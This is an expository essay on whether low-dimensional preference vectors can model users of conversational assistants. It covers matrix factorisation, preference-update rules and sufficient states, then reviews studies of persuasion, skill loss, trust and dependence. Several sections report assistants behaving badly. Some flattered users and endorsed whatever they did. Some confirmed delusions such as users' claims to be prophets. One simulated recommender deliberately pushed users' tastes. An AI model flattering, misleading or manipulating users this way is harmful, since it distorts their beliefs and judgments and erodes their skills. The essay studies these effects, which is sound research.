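# Can a low-dimensional latent state represent a user talking to a conversational assistant?

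## What is a preference vector, and when would it count as representing a user?

A recommender system is software that selects the few films, songs, articles or products from a large stock that a particular person is likely to want. Many such systems represent each person by a preference vector, a list of perhaps a few dozen numbers that stands for the person's tastes. The system holds a similar list for every item and recommends the items whose lists best match the person's. In some mathematical models of recommendation, the vector also changes as the user consumes what the system shows, so the same numbers describe both the person's tastes and the system's effect on them.

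Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pose a harder version of this modelling problem. Someone who talks to an assistant for months may change their mind about a fact, adopt a new plan, think better or worse of themselves, lose the ability to do something unaided, or start accepting what the assistant says without checking it. It is an open question whether a low-dimensional latent state can represent these changes. "Latent" means that the system has to infer the numbers in the state from behaviour because it can't observe them directly. "Low-dimensional" means, roughly, that there are few of them. An "item" is anything the system can show and the user can react to, so for an assistant an item is a reply.

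### How a system learns tastes from ratings

In the standard model, each user is a vector p and each item a vector q in the same d-dimensional space. The user's affinity for the item, meaning how much they like it, is the inner product p · q, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the two coordinates are seriousness and quirkiness, a user at (−0.8, 0.3) dislikes serious films and mildly likes quirky ones. Their affinity for a silly, slightly odd comedy at (−0.9, 0.2) is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. For an equally odd tragedy at (0.9, 0.2), it is −0.72 + 0.06 = −0.66.

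Nobody has to choose the coordinates in advance. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain how a system can learn them from ratings alone. Their main example is the data that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released in 2006 for a public contest: more than 100 million star ratings, from about 500,000 customers, of more than 17,000 films. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, those ratings fill a little over 1 per cent of the cells. Matrix factorisation predicts the rest. It looks for one vector per customer and one per film that together minimise

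the sum, over all known ratings r, of (r − p · q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises long vectors, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the method would fit noise in the few ratings each customer has given and predict the missing ones badly. One common way to find the minimum is to go through the ratings one at a time, compute the error e = r − p · q, then add a small multiple of eq − λp to p and the same multiple of ep − λq to q. When a customer rates a film higher than predicted, this moves the customer's and film's vectors towards each other. Another way is to fix all the film vectors and solve exactly for the customer vectors, then fix the customer vectors and solve for the film vectors, and keep alternating.

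Koren and colleagues also separate out rating differences that are not a matter of taste. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually does 0.5 better than average and Joe usually marks 0.3 below it, then the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9 before his vector is used. The vector only has to account for the difference between that estimate and his actual rating. On the Netflix data, the first coordinate ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream formula to quirky independent film. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were close together on those two coordinates and were separated only on the third. These descriptions of the axes are interpretations that people added afterwards.

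A more flexible formula than the inner product is not necessarily better. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) reran the experiments from an influential paper in which a small neural network replaced the inner product, and found that a properly tuned inner product did substantially better. Although such a network can in theory approximate any function, they had trouble getting one to learn even the inner product.

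### How the vector comes to move

Basic matrix factorisation assumes that users' tastes don't change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that assuming one true table of ratings means assuming that nobody's preferences change. Koren and colleagues recognised that preferences do change. For example, a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Their fuller model therefore makes the user's vector a function of time, p(t), and keeps the item vectors fixed. This model can capture the thriller fan's change in taste, but it has no term for what the system showed them, so it can't be used to predict what effect other recommendations would have had.

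Models that can answer this question share a form that *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sets out for AI systems in general. The user has an internal state. An update rule gives the next state from the current state and what the system has just shown. A readout gives the user's visible behaviour, such as a click or a rating, from the state and the item. Both may include random disturbances. Dean and colleagues rewrite many published models of viewers in this notation. The state is usually a preference vector, though some models use a single number or a count of how often the user has met each kind of item.

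One of the simplest update rules comes from Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. All their vectors have length one, so affinities run from −1 to 1. When the system shows item q, the user's vector becomes

p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length one,

where the step size η says how impressionable the user is. The shift is proportional to affinity. A liked item pulls the vector towards itself, a disliked item pushes it away, and an item that leaves the user cold has no effect. The technical name is biased assimilation, and the idea comes from models of how opinions polarise. It is an assumption about people, not a measurement of them.

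Some numbers make the rule concrete. Let the item be (1, 0) and the user (0.6, 0.8), so that the affinity is 0.6, and let η be 0.5. The update adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first coordinate, which gives (0.9, 0.8). That vector has length 1.204; dividing by it gives (0.747, 0.664). One showing has raised the user's affinity from 0.6 to about 0.75. Two more showings of the same item raise it to 0.86 and then 0.93. In general, if a is the affinity before a showing and a′ the affinity after it,

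1/a′² − 1 = (1/a² − 1) / (1 + η)².

Here the quantity on the right-hand side starts at 1.78 and shrinks by a factor of 2.25 each time, to 0.79, 0.35 and 0.16. (The formula is a step in the proof of Dean and Morgenstern's Proposition 1. The proposition itself has an exponent of −t for a constant step size where the proof has −2t, and direct calculation agrees with the proof.)

The other coordinate also changes, falling from 0.80 to 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37, although the system never showed the user anything that bears on it. An item at (0, 1), which this user initially liked better than the repeated one, has lost more than half its appeal. This happens because the vector's length is fixed, so one coordinate can grow only if the other shrinks. A real person's tastes may or may not trade off in this way.

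Under biased assimilation, a system can get nearly perfect ratings by repeatedly showing the user almost anything they mildly like. Dean and Morgenstern therefore treat maximising ratings as close to trivial, and the rest of their paper covers how to keep a user's tastes near their starting point and how to recover that starting point from the user's reactions.

Other update rules keep the vector and change only how it moves. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, formalise three effects from experimental psychology:

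- Under mere exposure, the vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the user sees, liked or not.
- Under operant conditioning, it moves towards an item that turned out better than the user had come to expect, and away from one that turned out worse.
- Under hedonic adaptation, it slides back to a personal baseline regardless of what the system shows.

Laboratory evidence supports each effect. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra viewing of a made-up product raised people's ratings of how attractive its proportions were by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But Curmei and colleagues present the equations as illustrations of a method. They don't claim that the equations fit real recommender data well, and they didn't test them on any.

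### From films to replies

Researchers have begun to use the same kind of state for generative models. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, define a user's reward for a generated text or image as the inner product of the user's vector and the output's features, which for text might encode tone, topic or style. Users pick the outputs they prefer, the developer retrains the model on their picks, and the users' vector drifts towards the average of what the model now produces. If the training data contains only these picks, an output that starts with a large enough advantage becomes the only one the model produces, and the users' preferences settle on it.

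*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant system that uses preference vectors. The system stores short notes on what the user has asked for, such as that code should be in Python, and computes a vector of 256 numbers for each conditional note. The user has two vectors of the same length, one that persists across sessions and one that resets to zero at the start of each session. The system multiplies a weighted sum of these two by a note's vector to move that note up or down the ranking, then puts the top notes into the assistant's prompt. It treats the user's next message as feedback on the notes it just used, with a word like "thanks" counting for them and "redo" counting against them.

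When a language model played the user, this mostly saved effort and avoided timed-out sessions, but did not greatly raise the number of problems solved. The result is useful, but it is limited evidence that a vector can represent a user. The inner product ranks notes about the user, not replies, and the vector is the system's own running estimate, which it adjusts according to what the user seems to respond well to. Keeping 256 numbers about someone can help a system even if that person doesn't have a 256-dimensional state.

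Two other recent proposals describe the state in terms closer to conversation. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants keep up with users as they change, represents the state as a list of attributes, each with a limited set of possible values. One attribute is how the user likes replies structured when they want emotional support. *HabitusMem* (2026), a design for an assistant's memory, represents the state as lasting dispositions, current circumstances and explicit constraints. The assistant learns about these only from the user's statements, choices, corrections and requests. Both proposals cover more than a taste in films but still centre on what the user wants.

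### What makes a state sufficient

Control theory has a precise criterion for how much of the past a state must retain, developed for agents that can only partly observe what they act on. In a conversation, let H be the full history of the assistant's messages and the user's responses. A summary s of H is a sufficient state if it predicts the user's future responses as well as H does, whatever messages the assistant sends from now on.

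Two conditions are enough for a summary of the conversation to predict responses any number of turns ahead. The summary must predict the next response to any message as well as the full history would, and each new summary must depend only on the previous summary, the latest message and the response to it. The summary can then be used to predict a response, updated with that response, and used again to predict the one after. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) gives a version of these conditions that concerns which responses are possible rather than how probable each one is.

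Dean and Morgenstern's vector passes this test within their own model, at least for a constant step size, because the vector and the next item determine both the user's affinity and the next vector. A vector of tastes alone fails under operant conditioning, because what surprises people depends on what they have come to expect. Two users with identical tastes but different pasts react to the same film in the same way, but their tastes then change differently. Dean and colleagues therefore add a memory of past ratings to the state, so even a low-dimensional state may need to include more than tastes.

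An assistant never sees the user's preference vector. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) explains that the standard sufficient summary for a hidden state of this sort is a probability distribution over its possible values. A single best guess at the vector generally leaves out how confident the assistant should be in that guess.

### Why few coordinates are not enough

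Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because the complete history is a sufficient state, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) includes in its definitions. The important property is how far the history can be compressed, and the number of coordinates does not measure this.

If every character is given a three-digit code and the codes are written in order after a decimal point, "hi" becomes 0.104105, and a transcript of any length becomes a single number between 0 and 1. Each new message adds digits at the end. This state has one dimension and loses no information, but it is useless as an account of the user because anyone who wants a prediction must decode the transcript and start from scratch.

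Finite precision prevents a vector from storing a long transcript in its decimals. Fifty coordinates of 32 bits each hold 1,600 bits, equivalent to 200 characters of plain text, so a vector of that size has to discard nearly everything in a long conversation. The other safeguard is a simple readout, meaning that responses must follow from the state by a formula like the inner product, with no elaborate decoder. If item vectors have length one, moving a user's vector by 0.01 changes their affinity for any item by at most 0.01, so users with nearby vectors must respond alike. Transcripts written as decimals lack this property, because two neighbouring numbers can share an opening line and lead to opposite requests.

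A simple readout also makes the model refutable. If the user's tastes are fixed, the state has d coordinates and there is no noise, then the user's affinities for d suitably different items determine their affinities for all the others. There may be thousands of these predictions, and any of them could be wrong. A state is low-dimensional in a meaningful sense when it has far fewer coordinates than there are things the user can have attitudes to, each coordinate has finite precision, and the readout is simple in this way.

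### Three standards for representing a user

A latent state that represents a user should at least predict the user's next response. Matrix factorisation was designed for this kind of prediction, and Netflix scored its contest by the prediction error on roughly 3 million ratings hidden from contestants. For an assistant, the response might be whether the user accepts an answer, objects to it or asks for another.

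Predicting how the user will change under different messages, including ones the system has never sent, is more demanding than predicting the user's next responses. A model can fail at this even if it predicts next responses well. One example compares biased assimilation, with η at 0.5, and mere exposure, with a rate of 0.4 (the fraction of the distance the vector covers at each showing). In both cases, the system repeats a single item, first for a user who starts out liking it and then for one who starts out disliking it.

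| Times shown | Liked item, biased assimilation | Liked item, mere exposure | Disliked item, biased assimilation | Disliked item, mere exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.75 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.93 | 0.65 |

For the liked item, the two rules never differ by more than 0.02, a gap that ordinary noise in people's ratings would probably hide. For the disliked item, they predict opposite outcomes, with one user coming to detest it and the other coming to enjoy it. A recommender that shows people only what they like would rarely collect the observations needed to tell the two rules apart. Similarly, the records of an assistant that seldom disagrees with its users may fit several accounts of how disagreement would affect those users.

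The remaining standard is being able to judge whether a change was good for the user, and a vector can predict well without meeting it. Suppose a system has moved someone's affinity from 0.6 to 0.93. Whether it has done well depends on whether we value higher ratings or leaving people's tastes alone, and the vector gives no basis for choosing between them. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that deliberately keeps pushing a user's tastes in the direction they last moved. It beat the usual method on engagement and on the diversity of what the user consumed, but the researchers still regard changing people's preferences on purpose for such ends as arguably undesirable.

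Control theory does not solve this problem. Its fuller definition of a sufficient state, as in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), requires that the state be enough to evaluate performance, but someone must first specify how to measure performance.

A state that meets one of these standards may not meet another. Dean and colleagues reach a similar view about user models in general, concluding that no single design suits every purpose. In their view, someone monitoring a deployed system needs measurable quantities, while someone trying to foresee its effects on society needs above all a simple model.

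### What a user has besides tastes

For films, taste was the natural thing to track. In someone who talks to an assistant, at least five other things can change, and each is a candidate for a place in the state:

- Beliefs: what the user takes to be true, and how confidently.
- Goals: the outcomes the user is trying to bring about.
- Self-image: what the user takes themselves to be like, in ability, character and standing with others.
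- Skills: what the user can do without the assistant's help.
- Trust: how ready the user is to act on what the assistant tells them without checking it.

These categories overlap. Trust is partly a belief about the assistant, and self-image consists largely of beliefs about oneself. They get separate entries because an assistant could change either one without changing the user's beliefs about anything else.

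A state is sufficient only relative to some set of responses, so a state that is sufficient for every conversation a user will ever have with an assistant could still omit the change that matters most to that user. Suppose a student has an assistant write all their code for a year. They like its replies as much as ever, so a vector of affinities still predicts their next message well, but their own ability to program declines. Their messages to the assistant may never reveal the decline, which would show up in an exam or when the service is down.

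## What have assistants been shown to change in their users?

Researchers have looked for such changes in records of real conversations and in experiments. The records cover a great many people but end when the user stops typing. In the experiments, researchers randomly assign people to talk to one assistant or another, or to none, and then measure what those people think or can do. This can show that the assistant caused a change, and researchers can also test people after they stop using it. However, experiments usually cover only a short period. Most of the sessions described below lasted about an hour or less, and most of the tests came immediately afterwards.

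### What conversation records can show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from mid-December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Suppose a user is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgments by pressing them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they then send.

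A conversation has distortion potential if it could lead the user to adopt a false belief, or to judge or act against their own values, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion or the user hands over a moral decision. The distortion is actualised if this happens. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the user's values are or what the user did next. They counted a distortion as actualised only when the user gave some sign of it, such as describing an action based on a false belief or coming back to express regret.

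One language model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, though allowing a one-level difference is lenient on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. Because they checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, these figures don't show what share of severe cases were actualised. They found no actualised distortion of value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since a user would have had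 to recognise that a judgment was not really their own and tell the assistant so. They think all their actualised rates are probably underestimates.

They also studied a separate set of conversations with user feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A system that learned a user's tastes from approval would therefore tend to record a strong preference for the replies most likely to mislead that user.

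Most loss of skill falls outside this study's definition of disempowerment, which concerns what happens to a person in a given situation rather than what the person is capable of. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device. That person has lost a skill without being disempowered. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. The student whose programming declines over a year would probably not count, and a single transcript could not show the decline anyway. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the same point about usage records in general, which contain tasks and outputs but do not show whether the user is becoming more able to do those tasks alone.

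### Beliefs

The best evidence that assistants change what people think comes from experiments on political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked online participants how far they agreed with a position on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person arguing for the position, and rated their agreement again afterwards. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Three such experiments had 4,055 participants in total. In the first two, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues.

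Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Earlier follow-ups had stopped at one or two months, including the one in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which used an AI system to argue people out of conspiracy theories.

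The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI system limited to a human debater's message length and typing speed made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

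Under a biased assimilation update rule, a message that someone dislikes pushes them further away. In these experiments, however, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a position and then talked to an AI system about it ended up supporting it. That looks more like mere exposure, if we treat the position as the item. The fading looks like hedonic adaptation, so an update rule for opinions would also need to pull them back towards where the person started.

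Agreement with a policy depends on what a person wants as well as what they believe. Still, representing a change in agreement seems to require a separate variable for each proposition. A conversation about one policy supplies claims about that policy, and someone can change their mind about it without changing their mind about the other nine in the study. But if people's opinions are correlated strongly enough, a few coordinates might represent their views on many propositions.

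But some of the beliefs that assistants affect would not be on any shared list. In Sharma and colleagues' records, potential distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. Matrix factorisation can assign coordinates to a film because thousands of people have rated it. It can't do the same for a user's belief that their sister is secretly resentful, because there is no data about that belief from other users.

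### Goals and value judgments

There is little evidence on whether assistants change their users' goals. None of the studies here tracked people's goals over months of using an assistant. The closest they came was measuring stated intentions and single actions.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that flatter their users or agree with them too much. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an assistant over eight turns. About half the assistants endorsed whatever the participant had done, and the others disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to an endorsing assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to a disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing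 to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

The experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison, so these gaps could be due to endorsement, disapproval or both. (The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) Users gave their ratings right after the chat, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The gaps in their ratings of being in the right were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. They also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one. Writing a message in an imagined conflict takes more effort than answering a rating question, but it is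 weaker evidence of changed behaviour than an apology to a real person.

Rating oneself as in the right is a value judgment, and this is the best experimental evidence that an assistant can shift such a judgment. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed. The endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants may have applied the same standards to a more one-sided account of what happened.

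The best evidence that an assistant can influence a single act comes from another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 2,888 participants. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, the AI system raised the average gift by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect, so an assistant can evidently get people to do something without giving them a lasting aim.

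So far the experiments have shown changes in users' particular judgments and intentions, but have not shown changes in general values such as loyalty. This difference affects how many dimensions a user's state needs. An intention to apologise to one's brother concerns one person and one quarrel, so a state that tracked such intentions would need an entry for each. Loyalty applies across many situations, so a few coordinates might be enough if assistants mainly shifted values like it.

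### Self-image

There is even less evidence that assistants change users' self-image. The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected are partly about self-image, since people who think they were right in a quarrel also think they behaved well. But the ratings concern one episode, and someone who feels vindicated about one argument may not think better of themselves in general.

Sharma and colleagues found that potential distortions commonly involved users' ideas about their own identity and abilities, as well as facts, predictions and what other people were thinking. In one group of conversations graded severe, users claimed to be prophets, gods or chosen ones, and the assistant repeatedly confirmed it. These users often arrived with the claim already formed, and the transcripts cannot show how much the assistant contributed to it.

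*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how junior software developers learn with AI, offers some evidence about ordinary confidence. One developer says, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI, and another sometimes feels that they wouldn't be doing so well without it. With 13 reports and no comparison group, the study can show that some developers have these doubts, but not how common the doubts are or whether AI use caused them. The doubts may also be accurate, in which case the change in self-image follows from a change in skill.

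These examples call for different kinds of variable. Users' doubt about their programming ability would need a number for each domain of ability, and their judgment of how they behaved in a quarrel would need one for each quarrel. Coming to believe that one is a prophet doesn't fit naturally on any scale. General self-esteem could be a single number, but none of these studies measured whether talking to an assistant changes it.

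### Skills

Experiments on skill take the assistant away and measure what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants in total. The most carefully controlled one used fraction problems. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, then a series of harder ones, either unaided or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three final problems. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had earlier had access to GPT-5 solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent. The session took about 15 minutes.

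In an earlier experiment, they found a larger gap, 57 per cent against 74, but the design probably inflated it. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People who struggled with fractions could still pass that test with the AI's answers, so the AI group may have kept more of its weaker members.

How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the better-controlled experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no AI. All the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. But people chose how to use the AI, so some of the difference may be due to the people themselves rather than how they used it.

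Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a more specialised skill. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, then take a quiz on it. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks. That group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent, though 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while the four who repeatedly got it to debug or check their code averaged 24 per cent. These groups are too small for the comparison to be conclusive, but the results agree with what Liu and colleagues found.

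Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from schools. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor pupils partly avoided this harm.

These experiments mostly show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. The programmers were learning something new, and the people who let an AI do their fractions missed practice that the others got. Neither experiment shows that an expert who delegates work for a year gets worse at it, though that may well happen.

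Skill needs at least one variable per domain, because practising fractions does not teach anyone a Python library. Even one per domain may be too few. In an exploratory breakdown of Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between programmers with and without AI was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may have taught them debugging in particular.

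Liu and colleagues also measured how often participants skipped problems, which they could do without penalty, and treated skipping as a sign of giving up. They suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, the state would need to include an expectation, as it does under operant conditioning. That one expectation might affect how someone approaches many kinds of task. In the better-controlled experiment, however, the overall difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

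### Trust and dependence

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people rated their trust in the endorsing assistant's competence 0.43 points higher and their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 7. They were also more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. These ratings are only indirect evidence that people would act on an assistant's advice without checking it, since the researchers did not observe whether anyone checked.

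Trust is a natural variable for describing the relation between a user and an assistant. One number may be nearly enough to represent it, because trust in competence and trust in integrity rose by similar amounts in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The two can still differ slightly. A warmer, more human-sounding style changed the effect of endorsement on trust in integrity but not on trust in competence. Trust may also depend partly on the domain, since a user might trust an assistant about code but not about medicine.

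People's trust also seems to be a poor guide to whether they are being told the truth. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A model of the user therefore can't predict changes in trust from errors in the assistant's replies alone.

The longest experiment on people's relationship with an assistant lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress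 at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. Because everyone was assigned to use the chatbot, the study can only compare ways of using it, not show the effect of using one at all.

Average dependence was low, at about 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and a person's early score largely predicted their final one. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. However, the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

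### Do the changes move together?

A low-dimensional state would fit well if one or two numbers accounted for many of these changes. Suppose a single number drove everything Fang and colleagues measured, with each outcome changing in proportion to it. Different ways of using the chatbot could then have larger, smaller or opposite effects, but the ratios between the changes in the outcomes would stay the same. If one way of using it lowered both loneliness and dependence, no other way could raise one and lower the other.

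The table gives the regression estimates from Fang and colleagues. All the estimates control for people's starting scores, and the comparisons of voice and topic also control for time spent.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
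| More daily use (not assigned at random) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

One number could account for dependence and problematic use. They change in the same direction in every row, and dependence always changes by 2 to 2.75 times as much. Loneliness does not fit, because voice lowered all three outcomes while personal topics raised loneliness and lowered the other two. If the outcomes are proportional to the state, the state needs at least two numbers to account for even these three. But the effects are only hundredths of a point, so the sign for loneliness could easily be wrong in one of the rows. The match between dependence and problematic use is also less surprising than it looks, since both questionnaires measure an unhealthy attachment to the same chatbot.

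Cheng and colleagues provide a test with much larger effects. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, they told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. AI systems wrote all the replies. An endorsing reply raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.55 points and their trust in the adviser's competence by 0.68. Believing a person wrote the reply raised that trust by 0.56 points. If one number drove both outcomes, this belief should also have raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.55 × 0.56 / 0.68, or about 1.3 points, but the researchers found no significant effect on it.

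So people can trust an adviser less and still be swayed just as much. This is a serious problem for any model in which trust controls how far each reply moves the user's beliefs. The experiment less clearly shows that both trust and beliefs changed within a person. Participants may already have trusted people more than AI systems, and the label may only have told them which adviser they were rating.

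Other studies found changes that occurred together, but these are weak evidence for a shared cause. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the AI group solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more of them. These two measures were bound to be related, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Skipping does not explain the whole difference in problems solved, because the AI group also tried and failed more often, on 23 per cent of the problems compared with 15 per cent.

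Sharma and colleagues found that both potential distortion and signs of actualised distortion were more common in conversations where the user treated the assistant as an authority, was attached to it or depended on it. This fits the idea that trust makes people easier to mislead. But the same model graded all of these features from the same transcript, so it may have given an alarming conversation high grades for everything.

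Shen and Tamkin provide a small piece of evidence on skill and self-image. The programmers who had used AI scored lower on the quiz and reported learning less, so at least as a group they were aware of some of the difference. Both groups reported high enjoyment, so a vector trained on how much people liked the session would have contained little information about who had learned the library.

None of these studies measured beliefs, skills and trust in the same people. Fan proposes linking records of how people use an assistant, with their consent, to independent tests of their skills, and varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Adding questions about beliefs and trust would show whether those change along with skill.

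Such a study would also have to report results for individuals, because average effects can show the minimum number of coordinates a state needs but not whether that minimum is enough. If half the participants became more trusting and the other half became less skilled, both averages would move even though no one had changed in both ways.

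## How many dimensions do people's preferences and beliefs need?

How many dimensions a user's state needs depends on what a vector with a given number of dimensions can express, and on how much of that range people's preferences and beliefs cover.

### What a fixed number of dimensions can express

Suppose a system gives every user and every film a vector with two coordinates, and ranks films for each user by inner product. There are 120 ways to rank five films, but once the films' vectors are fixed, the system can produce at most 20 of them, whatever the users' vectors are. Two films tie for a user whose vector is at right angles to the difference between the films' vectors, so each pair of films has a line through the origin where they tie. Five films make ten pairs, and the ten lines cut the plane into at most 20 sectors. All the users in a sector rank the films identically.

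Thomas Cover worked out the general count in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (1967), and mathematicians still work on related problems, as in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (2021). Let Q(n, d) be the number of rankings of n items that d dimensions allow, when the items are in general position (no three on a line, and no similar coincidences). Then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1),

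starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2.

This formula comes from adding a new item to n old ones. Users who share one ranking of the old items may place the new item differently, and it can move up or down a place only by tying with an old item on the way. Each old ranking therefore becomes one new ranking, plus one more for each old item that the new item ties with for some of these users. The users for whom the new item ties with a particular old item form a space with one dimension fewer, in which the old items have Q(n, d − 1) rankings. There are n old items, so the ties add nQ(n, d − 1) rankings, which is the last term.

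| Items | All rankings | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 |

For five films in three dimensions, the recurrence gives 24 + 4 × 12 = 72. Counting regions directly gives the same number. The ten ties are now planes through the origin, and ten such planes can cut space into at most 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 regions. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) use this standard formula in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* to bound the number of rankings a recommender can produce. The count here is lower because anyone who is indifferent between films a and b, and between b and c, is also indifferent between a and c, so the three planes for any three films meet in a line. This removes two regions, where users would prefer a to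 b, b to c and c to a, or the reverse. Five films contain ten sets of three, which leaves 92 − 20 = 72 regions.

Representing all 120 rankings of five items takes four dimensions. In general, representing every ranking of n items takes n − 1 dimensions, so a vector much shorter than the list of items rules out most rankings.

### Limits on preference models and search

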